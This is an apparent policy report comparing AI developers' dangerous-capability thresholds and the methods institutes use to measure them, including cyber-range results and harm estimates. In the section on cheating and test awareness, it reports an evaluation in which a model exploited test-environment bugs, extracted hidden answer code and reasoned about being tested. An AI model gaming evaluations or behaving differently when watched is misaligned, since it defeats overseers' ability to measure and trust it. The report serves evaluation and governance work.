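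The higher thresholds also differ in which users they consider. OpenAI's Critical level concerns helping experts, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns replacing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, reports a trial in which biology PhD graduates worked on catastrophic scenarios. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. OpenAI's Critical level concerns those people, so Anthropic's finding does not settle whether the model would have reached that level.

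Baselines that look similar can give different results as technology changes. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world "without generative AI". If both applied to the same danger, they would have given similar results at first, because the generative models of 2021 were weak. As tools without generative AI improve, the baseline fixed in 2021 becomes the stricter of the two. For example, if a new database containing no generative AI gave novices as much help as a language model does, the model would still provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 but almost none over today's world without generative AI.

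Baselines for cyberattacks can't yet be compared because, as Anterola and colleagues note, OpenAI specifies none for either of its cyber levels. A drafter who applied the 2021 baseline from biology to cyberattacks would be inventing part of OpenAI's threshold.

### Severity and the burden of proof

A single company can use two standards of severity. When Anthropic concludes in the Mythos Preview card that "catastrophic risks remain low", it means risks on the global scale of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It gives the much lower bar it uses for regulators only in a footnote. An official who missed the footnote could wrongly think the conclusion covers a $2 billion cyberattack.

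Developers also differ in how they treat inconclusive evidence, and the wording of their thresholds often gives no guidance. OpenAI defines its High level for biology by what a model "can provide", which doesn't cover cases where evaluators can't tell. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High despite having no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for CBRN weapons. This could mean that the company had ruled out the capability, or only that it had not found proof of it. "Not reached" can't be compared across companies until an inventory records which of these each developer means.

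Anthropic places the burden of proof differently at its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, since doubt led to safeguards for existing weapons but not for new ones. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for existing weapons, but applied strong protections anyway. In July 2026, it likewise treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capability covered by that threshold. For new weapons, it admitted "substantial uncertainty" but judged that Mythos Preview was below the threshold and that the risk would stay low even with general release.

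The burden of assuming the worst may explain the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that where it already has the necessary safeguards, it may analyse a possible crossing in less detail, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. Assuming the worst then takes little extra work. The rule for inconclusive evidence matters most when that assumption would require the company to build new safeguards or delay a release.

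### What a crossing triggers

Before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place, whereas Google DeepMind must have a safety case. A developer could install every safeguard on a list without knowing whether they were enough. That might satisfy a requirement for safeguards but not one for a safety case. A developer might also be able to make a safety case without adding any safeguards.

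Schuett and colleagues found that experts broadly wanted companies to report crossings but agreed on little else. Of the 98 statements, one of the most divisive was that capability thresholds should decide whether development pauses. Respondents were exactly neutral (0.00) on a strict rule barring companies from deploying any model above a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

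Pausing when a model crosses a red line received much stronger support, at 1.27. But the survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards exist, so anyone who accepted that definition had already accepted most of the case for a pause. The result is weak evidence that the same experts would support a pause at a developer's High or Critical level, which the developer believes it can manage with safeguards.

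### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model with strong hacking abilities, within 16 days of each other.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and classified it as High for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company then introduced safeguards for the release, launched a programme called Trusted Access, and published test results against criteria it had specified in advance. They consider this an example of a threshold working as intended.

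Anthropic had published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the later of two evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed all 32 steps of the same simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* because the policy had no cyber threshold.

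Anthropic still restricted the model, and more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5. It decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests automatically, so that defenders could work freely. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company announced no plans for a commercial release.

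Anthropic says in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its next steps did not stem from those requirements either. Later in April it released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. The announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, describes this as preparation for the eventual broad release of models in Mythos Preview's class.

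Anterola and colleagues conclude that the two companies responded differently because only one had a formal cyber threshold. This is correct about the procedure but could mislead about the outcome, since both companies took precautions and Anthropic's model reached fewer people. The companies differed in what outsiders could expect of them, because OpenAI had said in advance what would happen at High and anyone could check whether it did. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, although its separate compliance framework does have tiers for cyber offence.

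None of the six causes explains this case, because each applies only when there are two texts to compare. Anthropic had left the threshold out, rather than using a word in a different sense from OpenAI. A drafter should record the missing threshold as a finding and the company's conduct as a separate one. Otherwise readers may mistake good conduct for a commitment, or take a missing commitment as evidence of bad conduct.

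### Anthropic's doubts about its own wording

Also in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its biological thresholds was not meant to be read literally. The threshold for new weapons then applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources. In the Opus 4.7 system card, which Anterola and colleagues quote, the company conceded that many models already gave such help if the words were taken at face value, but it called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was about. It had made the same point in the Mythos Preview card days earlier.

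The word "help" was too broad. A model that makes scientists more productive in general helps a weapons team just as it helps any other laboratory. Anthropic had meant much greater help, comparable to giving the team continuous access to a world-leading expert. It tested its models against that intended meaning, found that they did not meet it, and announced that it would probably revise the wording.

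Two careful evaluators could therefore have examined the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, depending on whether they followed the policy's wording or its purpose. The purpose had some basis in an earlier version of the policy, which referred to raising people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed programme. But the company whose models were being assessed also decided which reading applied.

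Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3, so that it now concerns whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is a harder test to meet. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the company presents the revision as a clarification rather than a change of substance. That description fits the new wording on how much help a model must provide, but the severity requirement has also changed and is now easier to meet. In April, the weapon had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy requires harm at least comparable to it.

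### What a glossary can remove

A glossary can remove a disagreement if both parties would accept the same answer to a clearly worded question. Examples include the phrase "significantly help", OpenAI's missing cyber baseline, which the company could supply in a sentence, and the term "capability threshold". Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, but warn that others use the term for the capability alone.

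Ambiguity can also make agreement look stronger than it is. The surveyed experts strongly agreed (1.47) that thresholds should be "future-proof". Schuett and colleagues later observed that the term could mean either that a threshold should survive technological change or that it should be updated often. Two respondents who wanted opposite things could therefore have given the same score.

Other disagreements, such as how much risk to tolerate, would remain even with perfect definitions. The participants in Paris saw setting a threshold as deciding how safe is safe enough, which involves value judgements that a number can conceal. Two institutes could agree on a definition of severe harm and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it each year is acceptable.

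California's law gives developers another reason to differ. It favours vague frameworks and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, has no penalty for failing to meet a standard shared across companies. A clearer glossary would not remove that incentive and might strengthen it, because a developer that copied a precise common definition into its framework would be easier to fine.

Commercial interest affects both where companies set thresholds and whether they report crossing them. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest agreement in the survey, at 1.54. Private-sector respondents were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They also leaned against separate thresholds for open-weight models, while the others leaned towards them. These figures need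 some caution because only about a fifth of respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and not all of those worked for AI developers. The survey also predates the current versions of all the developers' thresholds compared here.

Companies often use secret internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The secrecy is partly commercial and partly for safety, because publishing a full biology test or the scenario behind it could help an attacker. However well a glossary defines what a test is supposed to show, an institute that cannot see the test has to take the developer's word for the result. Confidential access would help with this.

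### The case for keeping thresholds different

Some disagreement may be worth keeping, because if every developer uses the same badly drawn threshold, they all make the same mistake at once. For example, if all companies had copied Anthropic's policy in early 2026, none would have had a cyber threshold when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview arrived. They would also have had a threshold for new biological weapons that, read literally, many models had already crossed.

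Participants in the Paris meeting similarly warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to every domain when there is much better evidence about cybercrime than about AI systems acting on their own. The survey respondents rejected a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67) but wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). These positions are compatible because countries can share a set of thresholds that differ from one kind of harm to another.

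The current variety of frameworks offers less protection than one might expect from their number. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers' biological thresholds are slight variations on the same question. A flaw in that question would therefore affect nearly all of them.

Anterola and colleagues answer the argument for diversity by defining harmonisation as a common minimum standard with a shared way of measuring it. Each company can still set a stricter threshold. Under the minimum they propose for cyberattacks, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to strengthen their safeguards in April 2026, and Anthropic could still have chosen to withhold its model. Competition might push companies down towards the minimum, but it could push them lower if there were no minimum.

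This answer works well if the common threshold is too lenient, since a cautious developer can act earlier. It works less well if the test behind it measures the wrong thing, because a stricter score on that test would also be misleading. Developers may also train their models or adjust their procedures to suit whatever test everyone uses. Institutes could guard against this by encouraging companies to base their stricter thresholds on different evidence. If a model stayed below the common threshold but crossed several developers' own thresholds, that would be a reason to re-examine the common one.

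## Agreeing how a threshold is measured

Two institutes can adopt the same threshold word for word, test the same model and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it. The wording only names an ability, so each institute has to decide how long the model may work, which tools it gets, whether to switch off its safeguards, how many attempts to allow and which of them to count, and any of these choices can change the result.

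Institutes can draw different conclusions from the same test results just by counting successes differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular, a security company that tested the model on 11 long hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 solved seven of them, but its average success rate was 26%. An institute could accurately report either that the model can solve most of the challenges or that it usually fails.

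### The 32-step network range

The best-documented case is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have completed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built it, estimates that a person would need 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

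A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the figure at 6 of 10. This time AISI had tested a newer checkpoint from Anthropic, a version of the model saved at a particular point in its development. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish.

"Mythos Preview" is therefore the name of two systems with different results, which are easy to mix up. Anterola and colleagues list the model with six completions and an average of 22 steps, but the six completions belong to the newer checkpoint, and AISI published that average for the older one.

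The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to pin down, because three sources give different figures. OpenAI's card, dated 23 April, reports that the model finished in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI's post from May reports 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues, writing in July, report 2 of 10 and cite the card, which OpenAI has updated at least once. None of the three sources explains the difference. AISI may have made more attempts after the card came out, or it may have used a different version of the model. OpenAI had given AISI two versions, one close to the product it was about to launch and one that refused fewer requests, and neither the card nor AISI's post specifies which one attempted the range. Until someone publishes the version, date and settings behind each figure, outsiders can't tell whether the figures conflict or come from different tests.

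### Token budget

A token is a short piece of text, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during an attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range. No model it tested could finish with a budget below 30 million. An institute that had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions in 10 attempts for every model, including the checkpoint that finished six times.

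A larger token budget helps much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the 50 million token limit. Because the effect varies so much, an institute can't correct another institute's score for a different budget.

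McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. A fixed budget that was generous for last year's models may therefore understate the capabilities of this year's models by a larger amount.

AISI sometimes keeps the token budget low on purpose. To track progress over time, it gives every model 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks. The cap makes old and new results comparable, and without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its trend. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. These figures are therefore unsuitable for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

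The right budget for measuring a threshold depends on which actors the threshold concerns. McFadyen and colleagues point out that large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while small ones show what people with less money could. For a threshold about help to "low to medium resourced actors", an institute could set the budget at what such people could plausibly afford. A threshold about states would need a much larger budget.

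Even a very large token budget may be too small to find a model's limit. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens. But three of the five models in the study were still making progress when they reached 100 million, so their scores are minimum estimates of their ability.

### Harness

The harness is the software, tools and settings used to run a model in a test. One such setting is whether the model is told that an answer is wrong and allowed to try again. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they were not.

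AISI's hacking tests do give this feedback, since they show the model when it has completed the task. That seems fair for cyberattacks, because an intruder usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked. Someone following a model's advice on biology might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether it was right. A biology test that corrected the model after every wrong answer could exaggerate how much the model would help in practice.

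Harnesses can also hide some of a model's ability. AISI uses a simple harness for its trend figures and expects that better ones would raise the scores. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple and treat their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Two institutes that use different harnesses may both underestimate a model, but by different amounts.

### Safeguards on or off

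To test for a capability threshold, institutes need a version of the model that refuses as little as possible. The American center, like AISI, had two versions of GPT-5.5, the launch version and one with reduced refusals. It tested the launch version first and switched to the other when the model refused.

"Safeguards off" can mean more than one thing, because a developer can both filter a model's inputs and outputs and train the model to refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5 on biology with OpenAI's content filters disabled. According to OpenAI, the model still refused so often on one test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from it. If an institute turns off the filters but leaves the trained refusals intact, it may report a low score that mostly reflects refusals rather than a lack of capability.

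A test with every safeguard on can instead show whether a model stays within a limit on behaviour, or whether a particular release condition is safe enough. If one institute tests with safeguards on and another with them off, they may reach opposite verdicts on the same model without actually disagreeing.

### Cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can change a model's result. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

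METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

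The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tasks. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It instead concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be right, but another institute could not reach the same conclusion by repeating METR's test.

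The right way to score cheating depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns software research, a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research, so METR's standard method makes sense. But if it concerns cyberattacks, breaking into the part of the system that holds the answers may be the ability the institute is looking for, and scoring it as a failure would then hide the evidence. The institutes would have to agree on the scoring as part of a common definition before anyone runs the test, because afterwards each party could choose the score it preferred.

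METR believes that testers can also influence how often a model cheats through the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hold back, or look for ways to satisfy the scoring software. Institutes can't easily correct for this because they don't know whether it raised or lowered the result.

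Institutes can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but this finds only the cases where the model writes its suspicion down. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and an institute without such access would have less to search. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

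### How many attempts are enough

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 67% of the time with one attempt and 90% of the time when one success in five attempts was enough.

In OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. This is a low bar, since a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios.

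Whether one success is enough depends on the threat. An attacker who can try many times unnoticed needs only one success, but reliability matters more if failed attempts alert the defenders. OpenAI gives this as a reason for requiring consistent success on another of its tests, which involves known flaws in web applications.

AISI made ten attempts on its range, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate, the share of attempts it would complete in a very long series. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, and the exact method, Clopper–Pearson, sets its ends at the lowest and highest true rates reasonably compatible with the result. A model whose true rate was at the lower end of a 95% interval would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would do this badly or worse equally rarely.

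For 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. For 0 in 10, it runs from zero to about 31%, so a model that fails all 10 attempts may still take over the network nearly a third of the time.

The difference between the two Mythos Preview results, 3 successes against 6, could be due to chance. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but these two counts aren't enough to establish that.

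### A rule that one lucky run cannot trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum on cyberattacks, under which a model crosses the line when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. They use the interval so that the verdict will not depend on "a single noisy draw". They also sensibly require evaluators to fix the token budget, the harness and the number of attempts in advance.

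The rule doesn't achieve this. A model whose true success rate was zero could never finish the task, so a single success rules out zero, however many attempts have failed. The lower end of the interval therefore rises above zero at the first success, which means the rule requires only one success. A model that finishes 1% of the time would trigger it in about 10% of tests with ten attempts, and in 63% of tests with a hundred. The more attempts an institute gave a weak model, the more likely it would be to declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

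The simplest fix is to require two successes. To exclude lucky results, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% would meet this condition in fewer than 1 in 200 tests of ten attempts each.

A better rule is to compare the interval with a stated rate above zero. For example, institutes could agree that a model has crossed the line when the lower end of its interval is above 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts. A model whose true rate was 5% or less would be judged to have crossed the line by luck at most 2.5% of the time, however many attempts the institutes had agreed on.

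| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Reported for | Lower end above zero | At least two successes | Lower end above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | GPT-5.5, by OpenAI | Crossed | No | No |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | GPT-5.5, by Anterola and colleagues | Crossed | Crossed | No |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | GPT-5.5, by AISI; Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
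| 6 | 26% to 88% | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The three figures for GPT-5.5 lead to the same verdict under the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, but under either of the stricter rules the verdict depends on which source is right.

A stricter rule also misses more of the dangerous models. A model that finishes 20% of the time has only a 32% chance of three or more successes in ten attempts. Running more attempts reduces this problem. With 40 attempts, the 5% rule requires six successes, which the same model would reach 84% of the time. Those 40 attempts could use up to 4 billion tokens, four times what AISI allowed for each model.

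Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first success warrants action because no model had finished the range before 2026, which made the first completion a real change. An institute that wants the earliest possible warning could reasonably choose "at least one success" for that reason. It should then state the rule in those words, because the interval makes the rule seem to guard against lucky successes more than it does.

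None of these rules defines what it means when a model does not cross the threshold. To show with the same confidence that a model's true success rate is below 5%, an institute would need 72 attempts with no successes. A common procedure should therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", when the interval includes the agreed rate. The institute could then run more attempts, or the developer could apply a precautionary classification in the meantime.

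### The Network's first guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started to agree on how its members and others should test AI systems. In February 2026 it published a list of points its members agreed on. In July it released its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers automated evaluation, in which software grades the answers, and is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

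The Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure before they begin. They should check that the test isn't saturated, which happens when leading models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. They should use one part of the test to find the prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance, and keep another part, typically 20% to 30% of the questions, for the final score. Otherwise they might choose settings that happen to suit the scored questions and overestimate the model's ability.

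The Network also advises evaluators to repeat each question, report the uncertainty, look for cheating, and mention any sign that the model recognised the test. They should record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. Such records would probably have explained why the three GPT-5.5 figures differ.

For most of these choices, the guidance requires evaluators to document and justify what they did, but doesn't prescribe a value such as a token budget or a minimum number of attempts. Evaluators should always grade models in the same way, but they may prompt them differently if the aim is to find out the best each can do. Two institutes could follow all of this advice and still get different results, but their documentation would help them see why.

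The guidance ends with a list of 27 terms, which includes "refusals", "sandboxing" and "trials" but not "threshold", "red line", "uplift", "baseline" or "risk". The main text uses "baseline" to mean a reference score, such as human performance on the same test. A common glossary would need to distinguish this from what developers mean by the word.

The Network defines "capability elicitation" as experiments that unlock or improve a model's abilities, and adds that this need not mean looking for the upper limit. An institute that tried to get the best possible performance and one that aimed for typical performance could therefore both correctly claim to have elicited the model's capabilities. To set a threshold for a red line, the parties would have to specify which they meant.

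The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which bears more directly on red lines than what it does cover. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets". The guidance wouldn't help two institutes that accept the result of 6 out of 10 as accurate but disagree about whether it meets that description.

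The Network also excluded tests of agents, such as the 32-step range, although it notes that much of its advice applies to them. Agents are AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. The Network left out studies of human uplift, on which most biological thresholds depend, as well as tests of safeguards and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which matter for loss of control. Its description of uplift studies gives an internet search as an example of the baseline, meaning the situation without AI. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds use three other baselines, so the Network would have to choose among at least four if it took up the subject.

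Members have tested models jointly, but the guidance's bibliography lists no report of those exercises. A joint test designed to produce comparable results would be a useful next step. Two institutes could run the same checkpoint on the same range, first with their own harnesses and then with a shared one, to see how much of any difference in their results came from the harness.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that, as of February, members had not agreed whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm. Without a risk model, an institute can report a score but has no agreed way to connect it to a threshold based on harm. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American center presents its part in the Network as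 technical work that should promote innovation and "reflect American values". This description leaves room for common test methods but gives little sign that the US wants the Network to agree on limits.

The French institute has come closest to linking measurement to thresholds. In a paper described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. With an agreed threshold, evaluators would know both before the test began. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance, which could then cover tests like the 32-step range. It has said only that it may address uplift studies later.

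## Deriving a common minimum from differing thresholds

Institutes that measure a model the same way still have to agree on which result is unacceptable. Most institutes have no threshold of their own, so the developers' thresholds are the natural starting point. The institutes would aim to agree on a common minimum threshold, or floor.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) sets out a method for deriving common floors from the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anterola and colleagues applied it to three dangers. They propose a test result as the floor for cyberattacks and a speed of progress as the floor for automated AI research. They conclude that the evidence can't yet support a floor for biological weapons. The idea for the paper came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines. No institute has publicly adopted the paper's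 proposals.

### Expected harm as a common unit

To compare OpenAI's cyber threshold, which is about ability, with Google DeepMind's, which is about harm, Anterola and colleagues convert ability into expected harm, the average damage per year. For each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each type of attack, the harm that AI adds is the harm calculated with AI minus the harm calculated without it. These differences are summed across all types of attack and multiplied by a factor for the release condition. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, lower for restricted access and higher for open weights.

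Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI adds $80 million. A developer that cut exposure to a tenth by vetting its users would reduce the added harm to $8 million.

The procedure comes from earlier work at SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risks. An analyst defines the scenarios, breaks each attack into stages, and estimates the harm without AI. The analyst then picks a test that indicates how capable a model is, estimates how much that capability adds to that harm, and combines the results. Leading models must not have saturated the test, independent groups must have validated it, and it must bear directly on the danger.

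Nuclear engineers have estimated risk in a similar way since the 1970s. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues point out that the method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system. An estimate of AI harm therefore covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include.

### The cyber floor

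A model would cross the proposed cyber floor if it fully completed AISI's 32-step range even once, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards, but the floor would not determine whether the developer could release the model.

Anterola and colleagues considered six tests. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because leading models already score about 93% on it. They chose AISI's range because it covers a whole attack and AISI has run it on successive models from several developers. The range doesn't fully meet their conditions because, as they note, no independent group has yet replicated the results.

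The floor is the lowest of several planned steps. A higher one would cover finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, and the highest would cover breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. These are separate because a model can advance on one without advancing on the other. According to the paper, AI has already reached the discovery step for open-source software, where one system of AI agents found 203 confirmed flaws that were previously unknown. But the paper gives no score for crossing either of the higher steps, so only the lowest is ready to use.

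An industry-wide floor also has to suit the developers that the proposal left out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider group. Meta's first cyber threshold was the fully automated takeover of a corporate network protected by best practice. AISI's range has no active defenders, so a model could cross the proposed floor and still be below Meta's threshold. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks but had set no threshold, and xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy". The floor would be a new obligation for several of these companies, which have not implicitly agreed to it.

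### The estimate of $67.9 billion a year

To show why the first full completion matters, Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from a model as capable as Mythos Preview if anyone could use it through a public service. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime without AI's contribution costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divided that sum among ten types of attack and estimated how much AI would add to each. The table combines the ten types into five groups.

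| Type of attack | Assumed yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses; ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
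| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The largest item is phishing, at $19.2 billion. This figure is based on the assumptions that criminals make 80 million attempts a year, that AI adds another 16 million, that 12% of the added attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000.

Almost all of these inputs are the paper's own assumptions; only the $500 billion total and the model's score on the range come from outside evidence. The paper sets the other baseline figures so that they add up to $500 billion, and it warns against using any of them for release decisions without independent validation.

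The added harm is proportional to the baseline. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the added harm between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. The baseline includes companies' spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report.

The estimate also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm in the table's first two rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. The paper concludes that public access to such a model would add well over $1 billion in harm a year, whatever the baseline and however well defenders did against common attacks.

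That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the paper varies these assumptions only one at a time and never varies the assumption that the model's 60% completion rate on the range is its success rate against real companies. The paper also calculates a success rate of 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of such an attack, and it acknowledges that the difference is unresolved. Using 8.4% alone lowers the total only to about $52 billion. But if the baseline is also $100 billion and defenders stop all the added harm in the first two rows, the total is about $0.55 billion, below the $1 billion mark.

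The estimate rises if AI also makes existing criminals more successful. The method's general formula allows for this, but the $67.9 billion counts only additional attempts. If existing criminals gained the same success rates as the newcomers in the first three rows, AI would add a further $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion. Reasonable readings of the same model can differ by a factor of 300 without any new evidence.

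### Where the harm estimate and the floor part ways

The estimate doesn't help to decide where the floor should be. Only the row for large companies depends on a model's score on the range. Anterola and colleagues still calculate $49.9 billion in added harm for a model that never completes it, so models well below the proposed floor would also have exceeded a limit of $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues say that the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

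The floor therefore has a clear test but no stated level of harm. An institute defending it to a developer would have to argue that completing the range matters in itself.

The $1 billion mark comes from California's law, which counts damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the figure only as a rough reference. The mismatch is large under the paper's own assumptions. Only the attacks in the table's last row cost $1 billion or more each on average, and AI adds about $10 million a year to that row, equivalent to about one additional successful attack every 380 years. Some of the attacks on software suppliers, which the paper values at $500 million on average, could also pass $1 billion.

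An official could therefore use the same assumptions to describe a model either as adding $67.9 billion in harm or as very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Before using expected harm, institutes would have to decide whether millions of small frauds should count towards a red line.

### What the release condition changes

The method is most useful for comparing release conditions, because it gives a figure for each. For a model like Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimate the following yearly harm:

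- $135.8 billion if anyone can download the weights
- $67.9 billion through a public service
- $39.3 billion through a public service with safety filters
- $0.32 billion if the developer vets its users
- less than $10 million if only the developer's staff can use it.

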